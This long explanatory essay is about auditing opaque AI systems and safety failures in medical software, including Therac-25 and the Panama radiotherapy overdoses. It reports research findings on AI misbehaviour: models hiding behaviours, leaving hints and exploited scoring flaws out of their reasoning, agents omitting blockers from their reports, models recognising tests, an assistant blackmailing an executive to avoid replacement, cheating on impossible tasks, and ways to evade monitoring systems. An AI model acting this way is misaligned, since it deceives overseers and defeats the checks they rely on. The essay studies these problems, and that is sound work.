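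In a follow-up, people who already knew the answer tried more methods. One was to have the model write the user's side of the conversation instead of the assistant's. The model had learned to hide its quirks only when writing as the assistant, so the text it wrote as the user revealed some of them. This method needs no access to the weights or training data, but it needs more control over the format of the conversation than a public chat window normally gives.

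*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), extends the experiment to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. An AI agent audited the models with different sets of tools. Tools for reading the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't improve the agent's results.

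The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since skilled people may get more out of an internal tool than an AI agent does. Still, *AuditBench* weakens the argument that white-box access is always better. It also suggests that the 2025 success made auditing look somewhat easier than it is. Marks and colleagues had used made-up documents to teach the behaviour, and models taught that way were easier to audit than models that had learned from examples of the behaviour.

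### What written reasoning leaves out

A user without access to any of this might hope to learn from the chain of thought how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often that is possible. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to A when the hint was added, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

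When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hints tended to be longer than those that mentioned them, so the models weren't omitting them to save space. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

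These figures don't mean that three-quarters of all written reasoning is false. A multiple-choice question with a hint is easy to answer without writing anything down, so the model has no need to mention the professor. MGH CLAI's *The AI Black Box* (2025), an essay from a group at Massachusetts General Hospital, distinguishes reasoning that a model must write out to solve a hard problem from reasoning that it writes out of habit. The first kind should be more informative. The essay offers no measurements and warns that future models may do more of their work in internal computations that nobody can read.

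Leaving something out of a chain of thought is also different from deliberately hiding it. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) describes tests in which models had to solve a problem while following an instruction about their reasoning, such as to think about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% when the instruction applied to its final answer. This is encouraging for people who monitor chains of thought, because a model that struggles to keep a word out of its reasoning will probably also struggle to conceal a plan there.

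The advantage may not last. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that in some tests the new model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### When the model reports on its own work

People who give an AI agent a long task usually read its final report rather than its reasoning. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work.

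Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up a year's invoices from twelve monthly files, and the March file is missing. She can look for it if the agent tells her, but if the agent just reports the total of the other eleven, nothing in the figure shows that a month is missing. The agent may have done nothing forbidden, so a test that checks only for forbidden actions would pass it.

She is in a similar position to the Therac-25 operator whose screen showed a tiny dose during a massive overdose, because the instrument she would use to notice the problem is itself wrong. She could open the files herself, but she used the agent to avoid doing that. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. That helps Codex users, but customers who use the model through other software can't assume that software includes similar instructions.

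### Models that recognise tests

An auditor wants to know what a model does when nobody is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were tests. If someone picked one of each at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human comparison group reached 92%, and guessing would give 50%.

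Recognising a test when asked about it is not the same as behaving differently in one, but even a modest difference in behaviour could spoil the statistics of testing. Imagine a model that misbehaves in 1% of tasks unless it recognises a test, in which case it always behaves. Without any recognition, it would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without a fault. If it recognises 90% of the tests, its failure rate in testing falls to 0.1%, and its chance of a clean record becomes

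(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

An auditor applying the usual rule would report with 95% confidence that the failure rate was at most 1%, but would have learned almost nothing about it.

Some current models appear to detect when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card reports more signs of this than before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

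METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, raised the same concern when it reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It thought the model's recognition of tests might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR still agreed the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. So even expert reviewers with confidential documents rely partly on a good record so far, as the Therac-25's users did. They have much better reason to, because so many people were using the model, but the record is weak evidence about rare situations or behaviour that users wouldn't notice.

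Test recognition also weakens Cen and Alur's best argument for black-box evidence. An answer in an audit certainly came from the system, but the system may behave differently elsewhere.

### Reading the internals

Interpretability research tries to find out what a network is computing by examining its weights and activations. If it worked well enough, an auditor wouldn't have to depend on what a model writes about itself, or on the model not noticing that it is being tested.

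Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives an idea of what is now possible. The researchers took 171 words for emotions and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters felt each one. They fed the stories back in and recorded the activations. In simplified form, the pattern for desperation is a difference between two averages:

v = average activation in stories about desperation − average activation in all the stories

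A researcher can then measure how strongly the pattern v is present while the model does something else. She can also replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the added pattern, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Without this second step, she would not know whether the pattern affects a behaviour or only accompanies it.

In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the desperation pattern increased the rate, and adding the pattern for calm reduced it. In programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, more of the desperation pattern also led to more cheating. Sometimes the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical while this happened, so someone reading only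 the text would have missed it. (None of this requires the model to feel anything. The pattern is a set of numbers that affects what the model writes.)

That is an advance on reading the chain of thought, but the researchers found desperation because it was on their list of 171 patterns. Nobody has a complete list of the patterns that matter, so the search can't rule out a harmful one that wasn't on theirs. A pattern also doesn't explain a particular decision. It may make blackmail more likely without determining whether the model blackmails someone in a given run, just as knowing that a driver is tired doesn't explain why she missed a particular sign.

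Researchers have used similar methods to study how models behave when they recognise a test. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing internal patterns linked to recognising a test made the model misbehave somewhat more in some cases. This is about the best direct evidence that models can behave better when they recognise a test, and queries alone could not have produced it. Suppression also gives auditors a partial remedy if they suppress the right patterns.

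### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside reviewers have gained a lot of access since 2024, when Casper and colleagues wrote that voluntary audits of the leading private models had mainly used black-box access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine internal models and their raw chains of thought.

Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developer didn't intend. METR published its view of that claim in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no special access to the models. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly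 because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

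A safety argument that depends on a model's limited capability needs good measurements of that capability, and those are getting harder to make. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do without harder ones. METR thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement partly on trends, information from Anthropic and poor choices the model made in an open-ended research task.

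Inside access can reveal facts that querying a model cannot, such as whether anyone is monitoring it. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers, one of them from Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for gaps in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that when the testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since reported that it monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

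Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators should work inside AI companies. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. These risks also depend on the company's procedures, which a test of the finished model doesn't cover.

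Two companies have now given outside evaluators internal access, on different terms. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements, using details from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

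| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Like an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and records |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

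The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of these limits. A company's newest and most capable systems are often unreleased, and Apollo's argument for embedding evaluators is largely about those systems. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will read them even though the public won't.

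What evaluators learn from staff can also be hard to publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the evidence itself or ask OpenAI to confirm it. This rule reasonably protects the company from rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether bad news is published. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

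Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily, but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to that. Mowshowitz also thinks that Goodfire's part, analysing model internals mainly for OpenAI's researchers, looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

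METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, particularly for a company worried about the pace of AI, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason. METR was able to list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

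Readers can compare the public and private versions in one case. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private report was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was true, but "about 2" would have told people more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

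Readers of these assessments can't check most of the evidence behind them, so they have to judge whether METR is competent and independent enough to believe. This is still much better than having only the company's account, because METR found problems and published them.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI's assessors will get far enough to do the same. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo may therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether the company's safeguards would detect it if they did.

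## What makes an opaque system safer to use?

A safeguard can block the harm from a fault that nobody has found. After the sixth Therac-25 overdose, the FDA still couldn't tell whether anyone had found every fault in the machine's software. Ed Miller of the FDA admitted this in a 1987 paper that Leveson and Turner quote, but he was confident that the machine's new safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

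Many useful safeguards leave the system as opaque as before. Some help the operator notice or stop a bad result. Others give assessors evidence of how well the system performs, or investigators a record of what it did.

### An interlock that ignores the software

AECL eventually added a circuit to the Therac-25 that cuts off the beam after one excessive pulse. It works the same way whether a forgotten flag, an overflowing counter or some unknown fault caused the pulse, so its designer has to know which pulses are dangerous but not why the software might trigger one.

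A device this simple is also much easier to test. Suppose the control software orders an overdose in 1 of 10,000 treatments, and a separate interlock fails to stop it 1 time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the chance that an overdose reaches a patient is

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

By the 3/n rule, testing the whole machine to this standard would take 30 million treatments without an accident. A tester could support the two separate figures with 30,000 clean treatments and 3,000 clean trials of the interlock, which she could trigger with an artificial signal.

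As with the three voting programs, the calculation depends on independence. Suppose 1% of the control faults have a cause that also disables the interlock, such as a shared power supply. The chance of an overdose becomes

1/10,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000011

This is about 1 in 900,000, or 11 times the original risk. A better interlock would barely help. Even if it otherwise failed only once in a million times, the risk would still be about 1 in a million, because nearly all the remaining accidents would come from the shared cause. Giving the interlock its own power supply would reduce the risk far more.

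The Therac-25's ion chambers had a worse version of this problem because the overdose itself saturated them. Users asked AECL for an additional fixed chamber to monitor the dose. By July 1987, Halifax had installed one itself, without needing the source code.

### Twice the dose in Panama

An interlock on a treatment machine can't help if the machine correctly carries out a bad plan. This happened at Panama's national cancer institute in 2000 and 2001. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent a team at the government's request and published its account as *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001).

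The institute's machine produced gamma rays from radioactive cobalt, so the dose depended on how long the beam stayed on. A planning program calculated that time. To protect healthy tissue, staff put shielding blocks in the beam and traced each block's outline on a tablet connected to the computer. When the program also mapped the dose inside the body, it accepted at most four blocks for each beam direction.

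One of the doctors wanted dose maps for treatments with five blocks. At first, the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation. They knew this would make the dose a few per cent too low, and accepted the error. In August 2000, they found what looked like a better solution, which was to enter several blocks as if they were one:

1. The physicist traced a loop along the inner edges of all the blocks.
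2. She traced a second loop along their outer edges.
3. The program accepted the two loops as a single block and calculated a treatment time.

The time was essentially correct if the two loops ran in opposite directions, but about twice what it should have been if they ran in the same direction. The program gave no warning, and its diagram of the blocks looked the same as when someone had entered them correctly. Because the new method was quicker, staff also used it for patients who needed only four blocks.

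The institute treated 28 patients with the new method before it discovered the error in March 2001. Doctors had noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in some patients the previous November and had asked the physicists to review the plans. The physicists found nothing wrong. They routinely checked that the patient's chart matched the computer's figures, but assumed the figures themselves were right. By the time the IAEA team arrived in late May, eight patients had died, at least five of them probably from the radiation. The team expected about three-quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications.

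Outside auditors had tested the planning program in February 1999 and again in February 2001, when patients were already receiving overdoses. They measured doses in a tank of water and found that they matched the program's predictions to within about 2%. But the second audit used at most one block, and nobody had told the auditors about the new way of entering several blocks, so they did not test the method the institute was using.

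A manual calculation could have caught the error. In simplified form, the treatment time is

t = D / (R × k₁ × k₂ × …)

Here, D is the prescribed dose, R is the machine's measured dose rate under standard conditions, and each k corrects for one factor, such as the size of the beam or the depth of the tumour. If the prescription is 2 units and the corrected rate is 1 unit a minute, the beam should be on for two minutes, so a printout of four minutes is obviously wrong. Even a calculation that was off by 10% would have exposed an error of 100%, and the physicist could have done it without knowing how the program handled loops.

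The IAEA recommended a manual check for every patient before the first treatment. If a treatment is too complicated for that, staff can measure the dose in a phantom, an object that stands in for the patient's body. They can also put small radiation detectors on the patient. This requires money, calibration and above all training. The IAEA admits that this is difficult in some countries, but it thinks even small departments can manage it with proper planning.

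Staff might also have noticed that these patients' treatment times were much longer than those of similar patients. But the institute was treating 70 to 80 people a day on one machine, and in the evening often only a technologist was present. A check that depends on someone noticing a strange number is weak when staff are that busy.

### When there is no second answer

The physicists could have checked the treatment time because a simple formula gives an independent answer. Most diagnoses have no such formula. A second radiologist can read the same scan, but she may miss the same faint tumour. A biopsy can settle whether a suspicious lump is cancer, but doctors don't biopsy everyone whose scan looks normal. For those patients, the best independent answer may be what happens to them over the next few years, which comes too late to correct the reading.

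Other checks are possible but take too long. If writing a report takes a lawyer an hour and checking an AI model's version takes ten minutes, she saves 50 minutes. If checking takes 55 minutes, she saves only five and will be tempted to skip the check. Summaries of long documents often have this problem, because the only sure way to find what a summary omits is to read the document.

An operator could check one in ten of the model's reports. This would take a tenth of the work of checking them all and give her a fair estimate of the model's error rate, but she would miss about nine-tenths of the errors. She could use the estimate to decide whether to keep using the model, but not whether to rely on a particular report.

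People can often limit what a system does even when they can't check its conclusions. An office could keep an AI agent from deleting files that have no backup, or require a person to approve payments above $10,000. These limits are interlocks too, so they have to be separate from the system they restrain. If an agent can edit its own permissions, its limits have the same weakness as an interlock on a shared power supply. Limits also don't prevent errors in the actions they allow, such as reporting a total that leaves out a month of invoices.

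### Messages, stops and first opinions

An operator can act on an error message only if it describes the danger. The message "Malfunction 54" at Tyler would have been much more useful if it had read "Dose may be far too high. Do not resume. Check the patient."

The screen should also show when software has changed what the operator entered. In 1987, the FDA learned that if an operator entered a very low dose on the Therac-25, the machine could substitute a stored value without showing the change. In Panama, the planning program could have rejected any outline whose form its maker hadn't tested. Rejecting untested forms is easier than predicting every mistake a user might make. The IAEA recommended on-screen warnings when users depart from the instructions.

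Operators shouldn't be able to clear a serious fault with one key. A better design would require a second person to inspect the machine and record the findings before anyone could restart it. Miller concluded from the Therac-25 that making a machine as easy as possible to use may conflict with making it safe.

This kind of stop is tolerable only if it is rare. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 treatments and the interlock also trips in 1 of every 100 safe ones. Staff will see about 100 false stops for each real one and will soon look for a way around the interlock. Reducing false stops therefore improves safety as well as convenience.

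A system that gives advice can prompt users to enter their own judgement before it shows its answer. In the dermatology experiments, people who answered first tended to defer less to the AI but ended up about as accurate as those who saw its answer from the start, so the direct benefit may be small. However, a hospital that stores both answers can count how often doctors change a right answer to a wrong one, and how often they do the opposite. Answering first can also help with tumours that the software misses, though a doctor who knows that the AI's answer is coming may enter a careless guess to see it sooner.

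Simply requiring a person to look at each output may achieve little. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a speech in which Marcus Schabacker, who runs the American patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, doubted how much protection nominal human review provides. If a clinician only glances at an X-ray that AI has already interpreted, the hospital doesn't know how many serious errors she would catch. It has to decide what she should check and then audit whether the check works. One way would be to slip in old scans that the software is known to have misread.

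Schabacker also wants hospitals to decide who has authority over a device before they start using it. One person might be able to override a single result, while another person chooses whether to suspend the device across a department and when to resume using it.

### Can the doctor review the reasons?

US law exempts some medical software from FDA oversight if doctors can judge its recommendations for themselves. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January, explains the four conditions:

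- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement and doesn't replace or direct it.
- Its developer intends it to let her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, in general terms how it works, which patients' data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag anything missing or unexpected in the individual patient's data. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary.

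Software for urgent decisions fails the test, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to regulate one kind of program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted trouble within the next 24 hours. A sepsis alarm like Epic's would probably fail for the same reason. The FDA also says that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently, though the countdown in the pathology experiment didn't make harmful reversals more common.

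More fundamentally, the test concerns what the developer intends and discloses, not whether doctors catch errors. The FDA says only that developers may need to check this "in some cases". Software that passes avoids FDA review because doctors can supposedly review it themselves. This is risky because people rarely caught errors in the experiments with explanations.

The information the FDA recommends is still more useful than most heat maps. A doctor who reads that a program has never been tested on pregnant women knows when to doubt it, even if she doesn't understand the calculation. This is close to what Ghassemi and the other defenders of validation want. Schabacker told his audience that "There can't be any black boxes", but he compared the disclosure he wants to a nutrition label. A label with details of the training data and test results wouldn't show how the program reaches its results,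 but it would help a hospital decide whether the evidence applies to its patients.

### Examining software like a doctor

Generative AI, including chatbots, is harder to assess because users can ask it almost anything. In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that doesn't change any rules. RAPS quotes the paper's warning that for these devices "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for the usual testing to be practical.

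*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts risks by how independently the software acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do. The levels of independence run from giving general information, to directing someone's action, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting entirely by itself. A chatbot can move between these levels during a conversation, for example if it starts with general facts about chest pain and ends by telling the patient to stay at home.

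For medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. According to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the device would first undergo standard tests of its knowledge, reasoning and safety. The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside real care without affecting it.

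Shadow deployment is a good idea because it uses real patients' data without putting them at risk. The comparison with doctors is less convincing. An examiner can infer a lot about what else a student knows from her answers to 200 questions, because examiners have long experience of what people who can answer one question can usually also answer. They have much less reason to assume that an AI model that answers the same questions correctly won't fail on an easier one.

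In the most important proposal, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

Whether monitoring can safely replace earlier testing depends on how good the monitoring is. Suppose a device's error rate rises from 5% to 10% after an update. If clinicians review 100 outputs a month and raise an alarm when they find at least 10 errors, they will miss the change that month about 45% of the time. If they review 500 and raise an alarm at 35, they will catch it about 99% of the time, with a false alarm in about 3% of normal months. So monitoring can work well for common errors if reviewers can recognise them. It is a poor substitute for earlier testing when the error is rare and lethal, because the first sign may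 be a death.

Updates are a particular problem because the company that sells the device may have built it on someone else's model. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models, which device makers could cite in their applications. This would let the FDA see information that the device maker might never get. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's analysis, stresses that the device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product. The device maker would also need a way to find out when the underlying model changes.

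Lenz thinks the FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a company should define what a generative device is supposed to do. This seems right, since nobody can say whether a device has passed a test without first deciding what counts as a correct answer. Leveson's finding about flawed requirements suggests that many accidents would start with flaws in that definition. Covington warns that formal policy may be months or years away.

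### Trust as a list of promises

Hospitals could demand better evidence without waiting for regulators. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026), Kelly proposes treating trust in a medical AI system as three promises that a hospital can test. Kelly separates trust based on understanding a system from trust based on evidence that it works, and argues that the second should decide whether a hospital uses it.

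| Promise | Evidence from the vendor | Breach | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Accuracy, and whether the system's confidence matches how often it is right | Either becomes materially worse than at deployment | Recalibrate, retrain or suspend |
| Scope and equity | The same figures for each group of patients | Results for a group become materially worse | Recalibrate, exclude the group or suspend |
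| Shift and uncertainty | How unsure the system is, and how often it declines to answer | Either changes materially | Retrain, test again or suspend |

The hospital's safety staff would verify the evidence every year, and again whenever the model or the patients change.

The first promise includes calibration. If a system is 80% confident in each of 100 diagnoses, about 80 of them should be right. A common measure sorts the outputs into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

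calibration error = Σ (nᵦ/N) × |share correct in group b − average confidence in group b|

Here, nᵦ is the number of outputs in a group and N is the total. Suppose a program is 90% confident in 200 cases and is right in 160 of them. In another 100 cases, it is 60% confident and is right in 60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and zero, so the calibration error is about 6.7 points.

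Calibration can give an operator a reason to doubt one output more than another, which average accuracy can't. A well-calibrated system that is right about 95 times in 100 might assign 99% confidence to 90 of its answers and 60% to the other ten. The first group would contain about one error and the second about four, so an operator who can check the ten uncertain answers would find most of the mistakes without knowing how the system reached its answers.

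That works only if the confidence figures stay accurate when the patients change. Kelly's third promise addresses this. In one version, the system passes a case to a person instead of answering if its confidence is lower than it was in 95% of the validation cases. Normally, that would be about 5% of cases. If it rose to 20%, the hospital would know that something had changed, even before it learned the correct diagnoses. But a system can give a wrong answer with high confidence in an unfamiliar case, and then it wouldn't pass the case to anyone.

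Kelly illustrates the promises with a prototype for screening mental health referrals, using data from 1,068 patients in Denmark, rather than with a hospital that has tried the scheme. Kelly also concedes that many of the measures have no accepted threshold, so each hospital would have to decide what "materially worse" means. A vendor will probably argue for a generous definition, but agreeing on a number before anything goes wrong is still better than arguing about it afterwards.

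The European Union's AI Act turns some of these promises into legal duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Article 13, as Kelly summarises it, requires that users receive the information they need to interpret a system's outputs and use the system properly. Article 14 requires that systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The text adopted in 2024 set start dates of August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

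Article 14 covers more than the FDA's test because it includes the power to stop a system as well as to review its advice. But the Therac-25's operators could have stopped their machine too, and that power helps only if somebody knows when to use it.

### Records that survive the accident

An investigator needs a record from the time of the accident, as the TruDi lawsuits suggest. The record should include the system's own data, what the screen showed, and what the user did next.

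Panama had much better records than the Therac-25 hospitals. The physicists could identify the affected patients from their charts and recalculate each dose. A visiting team from a cancer hospital in Houston reproduced the error, then confirmed it by repeating the calculation for two patients with a different planning program. None of these investigators needed to know why the program gave the wrong treatment time, and the Houston team never fully explained why it did.

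The warning also spread much faster than in the 1980s, when the hospital in Yakima could rely only on what AECL told it. The IAEA reported that Panama had agreed to share the lessons urgently with other countries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned its licensees in *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001) before it had the full details, though it didn't require them to do anything. Physicists elsewhere could check whether they were entering blocks the same way.

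ECRI is trying to do something similar for AI. In August, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reported that healthcare providers could now submit AI problems to the nonprofit's existing network. ECRI had begun to receive reports by November, according to Health Data Management. Schabacker said that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time, but he gave no timetable and named no participating hospitals.

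The two projects complement each other. Reports can describe strange failures that no one thought to measure. Regular measurement can reveal a slow decline, and it could also supply the usage figures that the FDA's database lacks.

### Who should answer for a mistake?

The FDA's discussion paper also revived a dispute over responsibility. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argued that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices.

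The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, published a broader proposal in late October. It would hold developers, healthcare organisations and physicians each accountable for their own part, according to Muoio (2026) in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* and Vaidya (2026) in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two risk axes but warns that badly calibrated regulation could discourage investment and keep useful tools from patients. That would be a real harm, as the many diagnoses that doctors miss without AI suggest, but it doesn't show that doctors should carry the risk instead.

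Providers have a strong argument about evaluation, because only the developer can test a model before anyone buys it, and the developer usually knows much more about the training data. Leveson and Turner argue that operators cannot be made responsible for verifying software unless they have some way to detect errors. A doctor who has 30 seconds to approve an answer with no supporting information can do little to check it, so her signature mainly determines whom the patient can blame.

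Some errors are easier for the hospital to catch than for the developer. A developer may not know that a hospital has replaced its scanners or that a department enters data in its own way. If the developer were responsible for everything, hospitals would also have less reason to look for such problems. Dividing responsibility according to who could have detected the error therefore makes more sense than giving all of it to one side.

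In Panama, the software's maker could have made the program reject the double loop, the institute's managers could have required manual checks, and the physicists could have tested their new method on a tank of water. When several parties share responsibility, each may assume that another has done the checking. Two physicists checked the figures on every patient's chart, but neither was responsible for checking the computer.
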